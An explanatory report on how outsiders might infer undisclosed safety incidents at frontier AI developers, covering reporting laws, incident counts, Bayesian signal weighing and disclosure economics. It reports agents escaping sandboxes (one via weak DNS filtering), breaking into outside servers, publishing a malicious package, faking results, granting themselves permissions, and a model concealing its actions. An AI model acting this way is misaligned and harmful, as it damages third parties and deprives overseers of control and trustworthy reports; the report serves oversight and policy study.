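# Indirect external signals that an AI developer may have an undisclosed internal incident

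## What an undisclosed internal incident is and why outsiders see so little

An internal incident is a safety or security failure that happens while a company is training, testing or using one of its own AI models, and that nobody outside the company knows about at first. It is undisclosed until the company tells the public or a regulator, whether or not the law requires disclosure. The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others. Outsiders cannot read these companies' logs, so anyone who suspects an undisclosed incident has to rely on indirect signs, such as a delayed release, a rewritten safety policy, a run of resignations, a burst of security hiring or an employee who talks to outsiders.

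Most of the incidents that became public in 2026 involved agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Anthropic set its Claude models hacking exercises and told them they had no internet access. The models reached real systems on four occasions, and in one case a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed (Lemieux and Abouzeid, *Deviant Machines*, 2026). In July, agents running on OpenAI models got out of an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other incidents don't affect any outside computer. For example, an agent may invent the results of an experiment or give itself permissions that nobody granted.

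The malicious package and the Hugging Face break-in left direct traces, meaning evidence on somebody else's machines. An invented experiment leaves no such traces, so outsiders could learn of it only through a signal, a publicly visible fact that is more likely if an incident has happened than if it has not. That signal would have to come from how the company reacted.

### Four reasons for silence

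A developer may not know that it has had an incident. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50. OpenAI's reporting implies that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions were escalated for review. Even if the monitors are good, nobody at the company knows about an incident that they miss, or that they flag but no person reviews. Even a large incident can go unrecognised for a while. At least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,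 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

A company may also know that something happened but still be working out what. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and waited a month to tell the Australian government. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that it did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. The disclosure gap, which is the time between a developer first learning of an incident and publishing it, can be long even when the developer acts in good faith. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were running and whether particular training runs taught the behaviour.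 It accepts that this could take weeks or months, though a narrower first inquiry could supply the basic facts sooner.

A company may also know enough about an incident to report it but have no clear duty to do so. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. Fischer and Presta treat the case as evidence of a regulatory gap, since no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an agent has broken out.

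The remaining possibility is that the company knows, has a duty to report and stays silent. This is hard to establish from outside. In September 2026 a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The headline presents this as a failure to report in line with EU rules, but according to the article, the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty applies, so OpenAI may not have had a duty to report.

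### What developers have to report, and to whom

Three American states have passed laws that require developers to report incidents, and all three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act, as amended and signed by the governor in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most of Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act places the duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over those providers on 2 August 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement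 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | First aggregated report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2028 |
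| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 1 January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None set in the article |

Each of the state laws also requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

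A developer can meet every one of these deadlines without the public learning of the incident. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain equivalent exemptions. The public can expect only a yearly summary with the names removed. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the listing in the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

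A second gap concerns models that a company uses only in-house. SB 53 obliges developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, but it defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use triggers no public report. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but those summaries are confidential too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for these models specifies what information about internal deployments a company should disclose or make public. The industry has no common practice either. In August, a coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed a framework for sharing reports of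 agent failures, but it would bind only the companies that chose to take part (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026).

### Why most incidents of 2026 arguably fell outside the definitions

The three state laws use essentially the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Any of four events qualifies:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
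- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside any test built to provoke such behaviour, and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

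Few of the known cases fit this list. The agents of 2026 stole credentials, published packages and probed government websites, but the provisions on model weights and loss of control can apply only when someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk requires a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars, far beyond a compromised server.

Only the provision on deception requires no physical harm, and it is less clear whether incidents meet its terms. Agents do deceive people, but one that hides a shortcut from the engineer who set the task has not necessarily tried to defeat the company's monitoring, and its behaviour is little evidence about the risk of mass casualties. However, a company whose agent fooled its monitors during a hacking exercise could not safely assume that the exception for tests applied, because the exercise was testing hacking rather than deception.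 The statutes do not define "materially increased", so the developer makes the first judgement, and nobody outside sees a decision not to report. Fischer and Presta concluded on 30 November 2026 that no breakout had clearly met the threshold.

The European definition is broader but no easier to apply. It covers any incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face qualified. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report it, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably did not cover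 the attack, because it caused none of the listed harms. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but filed no formal report on RubyGems. This does not settle the matter, because a company can report out of caution, especially since the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

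### How many incidents there are

The largest published figure comes from anonymous sources cited in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 26 September. According to the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which frontier models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The episodes included escapes from sandboxes, hijacked websites and attempts to get past monitors, and many had not become public.

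The Axios figure mostly measures how often models misbehave under observation, and is a poor guide to how many serious failures the companies have not disclosed. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused any outside harm. The companies also carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small rate of misbehaviour yields a large count. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of adversarial experiments, where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 escape attempts.

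METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, gives a far smaller figure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and was deceptive in some way.

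METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the online catalogue that goes with the report, traces 18 of the 44 cases to METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. The companies in the assessment shared the last two anonymously. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's publications, and none comes from a public document by Google or Meta. A developer that publishes more will supply more entries, so these counts don't show whose models behave worst.

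Criminologists call what such a list omits the "dark figure", meaning the crime that never enters the record. An offence reaches police statistics only if somebody notices it, somebody reports it and an officer writes it down, so a rise in recorded burglary can mean more burglaries or only more reports. Lemieux and Abouzeid, two criminologists who analysed 18 of the AI incidents, give the same warning about their own material, which they call "selected by disclosure and by observed departure", and they decline to estimate from it how often such behaviour occurs.

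Researchers can estimate part of the dark figure of ordinary crime with victim surveys, which ask a random sample of households what happened to them, whether or not anyone called the police. No comparable survey exists for AI incidents, because many have no outside victim and nobody can draw a random sample of a developer's transcripts without the developer's consent. METR's assessment is probably the nearest thing so far, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. METR also notes that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all if the companies had applied it. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that did erase its evidence would be the least likely to appear in the catalogue.

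### From the incident to the outsider's reading

The dark figure includes both incidents the company never noticed and incidents it noticed but didn't report. Indirect signals can help only with the second kind, because a company reacts only to what it knows. For an outsider to detect an incident, the company must notice it and react, the reaction must leave a public trace, and the outsider must interpret that trace correctly. If each of these four steps succeeded half the time (an invented figure), outsiders would correctly identify one incident in sixteen.

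A developer won't know about an incident if its monitors miss the event or no person reads the flag. It then won't react, so outsiders depend on a direct trace of the event. For example, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The developer's reaction can also be too small for outsiders to notice. If an engineer closes the hole in a sandbox in an afternoon and the team carries on, the incident doesn't lead to a delayed release or a resignation.

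A company's response to an incident may be large and still leave no public trace. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was pausing training on its most capable models, and a spokesperson told Mills that this was not the first such pause. Outsiders can't see a pause in training unless the company announces it or it lasts long enough to delay a product. A confidential report to a state agency is just as hard for them to see.

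The last link depends on how an outsider interprets the signal. A release delayed by an incident looks much like one delayed because the company is short of chips, so an outsider can mistake either for the other.

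## How to work out what a signal is worth

A delayed release can have many causes, but it is still evidence of an incident if incidents make delays more common. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows how much such evidence should change an observer's mind. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that there has been an incident with the probability that there hasn't. A probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns odds back into a probability, so 1 to 19 becomes 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

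The odds before the signal come from the base rate, which is how often incidents of this kind happen. The likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears when there is an incident, divided by how often it appears when there is none. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the signal is equally common in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral.

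### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a severe undisclosed incident in 5% of quarters. Some signal, such as a delayed release, appears in 40% of the quarters with an incident and in 15% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 15, or about 2.7. The initial 5% probability is equivalent to odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 2.7 gives 2.7 to 19, so the signal raises the probability of an incident from 5% to about 12%.

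Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 2,000 quarters, 100 have an incident, and the signal appears in 40 of them. It also appears in 285 of the 1,900 quarters without an incident. The signal therefore appears in 325 quarters, and in 285 of these it is a false alarm. Seeing the signal more than doubles the probability of an incident, but there is still an 88% chance that there was none.

The resulting probability of an incident depends heavily on the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, the same signal gives a probability of under 3%, and with a base rate of 20% it gives 40%. Two people who agree on how strong a signal a delayed release is can still disagree about whether there has been an incident, because they assume different base rates.

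The absence of a signal is also evidence, though usually weak. In this example, no signal appears in 60% of quarters with an incident and 85% of quarters without one. The ratio of these is about 0.7, so a quarter with no signal lowers the probability of an incident from 5% to 3.6%.

### Several signals at once

An observer who sees several signals can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signals are independent. This means that, once we know whether there has been an incident, seeing one signal doesn't make the others any more or less likely. Three independent signals, each with a ratio of 2.7, have a joint ratio of about 20, which raises the probability of an incident from 5% to about 50%, as would a single signal with a ratio of 20.

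Signals from one company are often not independent. A developer that merges two research groups may postpone a release, lose several senior people and rewrite its safety framework within a few weeks, all without an incident. If each signal appeared independently in 15% of quarters without an incident, all three would appear together in only 0.3% of those quarters. Reorganisations might raise that to 3%. If the three appear together in 12% of quarters with an incident, their joint ratio is 12 ÷ 3, or 4, and the probability of an incident rises only to about 17%.

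| What the observer sees | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an incident (5% before) |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.7 | 3.6% |
| One signal | 2.7 | 12% |
| Three signals that often share a cause | 4 | 17% |
| Three independent signals | 19 | 50% |
| One strong signal | 20 | 51% |

In the case of the reorganisation, the first signal contributes a ratio of 2.7 and the other two together contribute only 1.5. To avoid overcounting, an observer should assess each new signal in light of the earlier ones. For example, once a release has slipped, the observer should ask how much more common resignations are after an incident than after an ordinary delay. Likewise, three news stories that rely on the same anonymous employee should count as one signal.

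Dependence between signals can also make a combination worth more than the product of its parts, if that combination almost never occurs except after an incident. An observer would need a specific reason to believe this, because companies often reorganise, miss deadlines and lose staff.

### Fixing the question first

This arithmetic doesn't help if the question is too vague. Developers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026, so the answer to "has this company had an incident?" is almost always yes. If the probability is already 99.9%, a signal with a ratio of 2.7 raises it only to 99.96%.

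A useful question specifies a severity, a period and a company. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and that OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July. Between those dates, an outsider could have asked whether an OpenAI model had broken into another company's production servers that month, which had a definite answer that was not obvious in advance.

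The base rate depends on the period and which companies are counted. If each developer has a 5% chance of a severe undisclosed incident in a quarter, and quarters and companies are independent, one developer's chance over a year is 19%. The chance that at least one of five developers has an incident is 23% in a quarter and 64% in a year. Someone who sees a suspicious resignation at one company and counts any incident at any developer within the year as confirmation will find it most of the time, even if the resignation meant nothing.

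An incident's severity affects both the likelihood ratio and the base rate. A break-in at another company is more likely to delay a release than an agent's invented test result is, so the same delay is stronger evidence of a break-in. But break-ins are also rarer, so even after a delay, a break-in may be less likely than an invented result. An observer should decide which kind of incident they are asking about before looking at the evidence. Otherwise they may start out suspecting a serious incident and accept a trivial one as proof of it.

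### What silence proves

When a company says nothing about incidents, an observer may suspect that it has something to hide. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more than buyers about a product's quality.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and the buyers know that he knows. He can stay quiet but he cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because if it held three apples, he could have got a better price by saying it held at least three. By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Silence gains the seller nothing, so he discloses the true number even when it is low, and even if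 he has no competitors.

Milgrom reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who holds several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but not misstate them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever he withholds, so his best response is to disclose everything. If these models fitted AI developers, any company that failed to publish a clean record would have a bad one. However, the result depends on buyers being able to tell that the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom mentions that one could drop this assumption by making the number of facts random and impossible to check, but he doesn't explore that case.

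A model of roughly this kind appeared a few years later in Dye (1985), *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In it, the seller only sometimes has information. Dye (2015) explains in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* that a seller without information cannot credibly show that it has none. A seller with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

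Suppose, for example, that the value of an asset is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the seller learns it half the time. In Dye's model, he then discloses values above about 0.41 and conceals lower ones. Buyers who hear nothing pay 0.41. That is less than the average value of 0.5, so silence is bad news, but only mildly. In Grossman's model they would pay nothing. The probability that a silent seller really has no information is

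(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + pG)

where p is the probability that the seller has information and G is the probability that the information is bad enough to hide. With p at 0.5 and G at 0.41, the answer is 71%. If the seller learned the value 90% of the time, it would fall to 32% and buyers would pay only 0.24. The more certain outsiders are that a seller knows the truth, the closer Dye's model comes to Grossman's.

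Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) argue that a share price can drift down while managers say nothing, even if they have nothing to disclose. They conclude that, in lawsuits over share prices, it is a mistake to assume that concealment caused all of a later fall.

### Why Dye's model fits AI developers better

AI developers are often in the position of Dye's seller without information. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, out of 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Because Anthropic did not know about the incidents before its July review, its earlier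 silence was not concealment, and any delay or resignation there between April and the review could not have been a reaction to them.

A company also cannot easily prove that it has a clean record, because even a sincere announcement that a search found nothing would leave room for doubt. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that Anthropic's first scan missed a fourth incident. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training or test runs behind two of its reported cases.

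Some developers are probably silent because of what they know. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may not want to publish stress-test results or vulnerabilities that suggest their safeguards are inadequate. Like the buyers in Dye's model, an outsider therefore faces a mix of silent companies, some that have found nothing and others that have found something bad.

Better monitoring and outside audits would make silence more informative. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review by METR that would include access to all the transcripts. If an independent reviewer could confirm that a developer's search had found no incidents, the developer would have a reason to publish that result. Outsiders could then be more suspicious of a company that had clearly run the same search and published nothing.

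### How a duty to report changes the meaning of silence

*Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) adds a legal duty to Dye's model. Firms whose value falls below a threshold must disclose it, and a firm that conceals a low value risks a penalty proportional to how much the market overvalued it. Three kinds of firm then stay silent: those that have no information, those that have information they may legally withhold, and those that are breaking the law.

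In their model, an informed firm with a duty to disclose obeys only if its chance of being caught is high enough. That chance must exceed one half if the penalty equals the overvaluation, and one third if the penalty is twice the overvaluation. The model also assumes that the authorities are more likely to catch firms that hide worse news, so the firms with the worst news comply and those just below the threshold take the risk. If developers behave the same way, a reporting duty should bring out the most serious incidents first, and the ones they illegally conceal should be those that only just meet the legal definition.

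Stronger enforcement makes silence a more reassuring sign, because fewer of the silent firms are hiding something bad. The detection rate matters more than the size of the penalty. In one setting of the model, 17% of informed firms with a duty to disclose comply. Raising the detection rate by half increases this to 44%, while raising the penalty by half increases it only to 33%. *No news is good news* (2016) also finds, using a different model, that the risk of being sued pushes managers to disclose bad news early, so investors take silence as a favourable sign.

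Penalties don't always have this effect. In Dye's 2015 paper, the seller pays damages to the buyers, and larger damages often lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset that the seller has said nothing about, which makes silence more profitable. The published version, Dye (2017), *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, finds that a higher chance of being caught also often leads to less disclosure. Fines that go to a government don't compensate buyers, so Franke and Simons's model is a better guide to laws that rely on such fines.

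A company may also avoid looking for incidents. Dahm, González and Porteiro model an agency that checks whether firms withheld information. They find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from gathering information. A developer that must report every serious incident it discovers may have less reason to read its logs. A duty to monitor would address this, but a higher fine for failing to report could make it worse.

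The reporting laws of 2026 barely change what the public can infer from a developer's silence. The state laws keep incident reports confidential, so the public can't distinguish a developer that has reported an incident from one with nothing to report. A regulator knows which companies have filed reports and can draw a firmer conclusion when a company hasn't, but only about incidents that meet the legal definition.

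An observer should also avoid counting the company's silence twice. The base rate in the worked example is for undisclosed incidents, so it already accounts for that silence. Treating the silence as an additional signal would inflate the result.

### What it would take to measure the ratios

Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of any signal for AI developers. Researchers would need a record, for each company and quarter, of whether a severe incident occurred, when the company learned of it and which signals appeared. A signal's likelihood ratio would then be the share of incident quarters in which it appeared, divided by the share of other quarters in which it appeared.

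Public disclosures can't supply a complete record of incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that an adequate reporting system would count the incidents that developers contained as well as the failures. They contrast company disclosures with an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Because the institute published the total number of runs, readers can work out a rate. The companies' own records are also unfinished. OpenAI has said its review of agent logs will take months.

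Using only the incidents that became public would probably bias the estimate. If a resignation leads a journalist to investigate and uncover an incident, the known incidents will include too many that followed resignations, and the ratio for resignations will look higher than it is. Mistaking quarters with hidden incidents for incident-free ones matters less when severe incidents are rare. In the worked example, if half the incidents stayed hidden and researchers counted those quarters as incident-free, the ratio would fall only from 2.7 to 2.6.

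The larger problem is that there are too few cases. Five developers produce 20 company-quarters a year, so a 5% base rate implies one severe incident a year. Estimating the 40% figure to within ten percentage points would take about 90 incidents, or roughly 90 years of data. Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying less severe incidents or using figures from other industries, but the results might not apply to severe incidents at AI developers.

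Outsiders can already estimate the ratio's denominator, which is how often a signal appears in quarters without an incident. If severe incidents are rare, this is close to how often the signal appears overall, and anyone can count delayed releases or departures. This rate also limits how high the ratio can be. A signal that appears in 15% of quarters without an incident can't have a ratio above 6.7, even if every incident produces it, so it can't raise a probability of 5% above 26%. To have a ratio of 20, a signal must appear in no more than 5% of those quarters.

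## Delayed releases and withdrawn models

An incident that forces a developer to stop and make repairs may delay its next model, and customers can notice the delay. But models also come out late because they perform badly or because a government intervenes, and outsiders often can't see a delay.

### How an incident delays a release

The fullest account of the process is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an 18 August post about the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned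 reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared.

Security repairs then slowed the work that did resume. OpenAI moved workloads into more strongly isolated sandboxes and extended its automated monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. Under the new rules, staff should pause a run if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This makes short pauses more common, including some for false alarms.

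An incident can also spoil a training run. If a model has learned to break out of its sandbox, the developer may prefer to restart the run and lose the time already spent on it.

Outsiders see only the release date, and a two-week pause won't change it if the schedule has three weeks to spare. If the date does change, outsiders can tell only if the original was announced or leaked. Otherwise they can only compare the wait with the company's usual interval between releases, which is a poor guide. If a developer released models at random times, averaging one every four weeks, about 14% of the gaps would last more than eight weeks. Outsiders would see nearly two such gaps a year even if no incident occurred.

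### The training pause of September 2026

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused training on its most capable models. The pause also covered evaluations and any use of those models with tools, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). Five days earlier, an agent working on an information-retrieval task had escaped from a training sandbox. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to contact a public chatbot.

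A monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the escape less serious than its earlier incidents, but it abandoned the training run. The reward system already penalised such escapes, so OpenAI planned a new run with more measures to keep the model to its task.

The pause may have had causes other than the escape. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing a review of several incidents from the summer. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, all of it public. In another, agents took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to. OpenAI said it would resume training "only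 when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

Without the announcement, outsiders would have had almost no way to notice the pause. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running normally. Four days later, the company launched 21 products, features and updates at its annual DevDay conference, according to *刚刚，OpenAI版Muse来了！GPT-6.1价格打骨折，被曝要融资超2000亿* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. New products run on models that have already finished training, so a company can keep launching them for weeks after it stops training.

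### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the eve of DevDay, *The Wall Street Journal* was the first to report that OpenAI would not release its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay, while *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) called it a cancellation but added that OpenAI could still launch the model later.

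Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It did poorly on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. Gangwar said this included more deception, with the model hiding what it had or hadn't done during a task. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead without asking the user for permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar".

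OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, but the public learned of the plan only when the press reported that it had been cancelled, so outsiders could not have seen a release date slip. The story was probably not an unauthorized leak. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, pointed to the quotations from OpenAI and presumed that the company had coordinated the article so that nobody would expect the model at DevDay.

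An attentive outsider might still have noticed that OpenAI had released version 6.1 of a cheaper model but not of its flagship, Astra. At DevDay, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra on coding and professional tasks at a fifth of the price. With version 6, OpenAI had released Astra first, on 3 September, and two other models, Sol and Luna, later that month. The change of order would have been a weak hint, because a company may launch a cheaper model first for purely commercial reasons.

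The cancellation is also ambiguous evidence of an incident. OpenAI described a model that failed its tests, and tests exist to catch such models before release. If GPT-6.1 Astra used outside services without permission during those tests, some of what it did may count as an internal incident, but the press accounts don't mention any affected outside system or connect the model with the sandbox escape of 20 September. The two events happened eight days apart at the same company, which suggests a link, but OpenAI was testing and training several models at the time.

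The scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly discussed what the decision meant for oversight. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release after poor safety tests. But he wanted a way to find out how OpenAI reached the decision, and independent oversight so that such choices don't depend on a voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem.

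Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and thought it odd that anyone would debate whether to withhold it. But he noted that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as a small step and argued for enforceable government rules. None of the three suggested that OpenAI was hiding an incident, but Barez's and Baronchelli's comments show how little an outsider could check, since OpenAI had supplied both the news and the explanation.

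### Whether earlier pauses were visible

Condon describes the September pause as OpenAI's second in three months, the first having followed the Hugging Face attack in July. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes that earlier pause as the first time OpenAI had held back development over safety concerns. By these accounts, there was one earlier episode, which had several parts.

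Outsiders learned of each part from OpenAI itself. In July, the company said it had shut down its model-testing systems to assess the damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. In early August, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The company disclosed the two-week halt to reinforcement learning only on 18 August, after the halt had ended. A listener at the conference could have guessed that training had slowed, but by then OpenAI's role in the attack had been public for about two weeks.

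By 1 September, Fortune (2026) was reporting that the pause had delayed Astra, the model that became GPT-6 Astra, by some weeks. Outsiders could not have measured this delay, because OpenAI had not published a release date. However, a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

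The Hugging Face attack explains only part of Astra's delay. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, whether or not an incident had occurred. The company also said Astra had played no part in the attack. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, and the model came out two days later.

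Even OpenAI's explanations are hard to reconcile. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI listed the attack as one of two developments that led it to slow down, but it told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". An outsider can't tell how much of the delay was due to the incident and how much to the model's abilities.

A developer may also have reasons to advertise a pause. Anthropic paused some training too, and on 2 September Fortune (2026) observed that the two rivals seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Both were reportedly preparing to go public. A company in that position has a motive to describe a delay as a safety measure even if it also had other causes, so a stated safety reason is weaker evidence of an incident than it first appears.

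### Delays and withdrawals with other causes

OpenAI had already cited safety as the reason for a delay in the summer of 2025, when it was preparing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It planned a mid-July release, then postponed it indefinitely for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, explained that the company could not withdraw such a model after release, which is a good reason for caution even if nothing has gone wrong. This was the second postponement that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025, and no incident that would explain the delay has come to light.

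Two other delays in 2025 had to do with performance. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, in April. In May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had moved its internal release target from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release. Meta did not release it that year.

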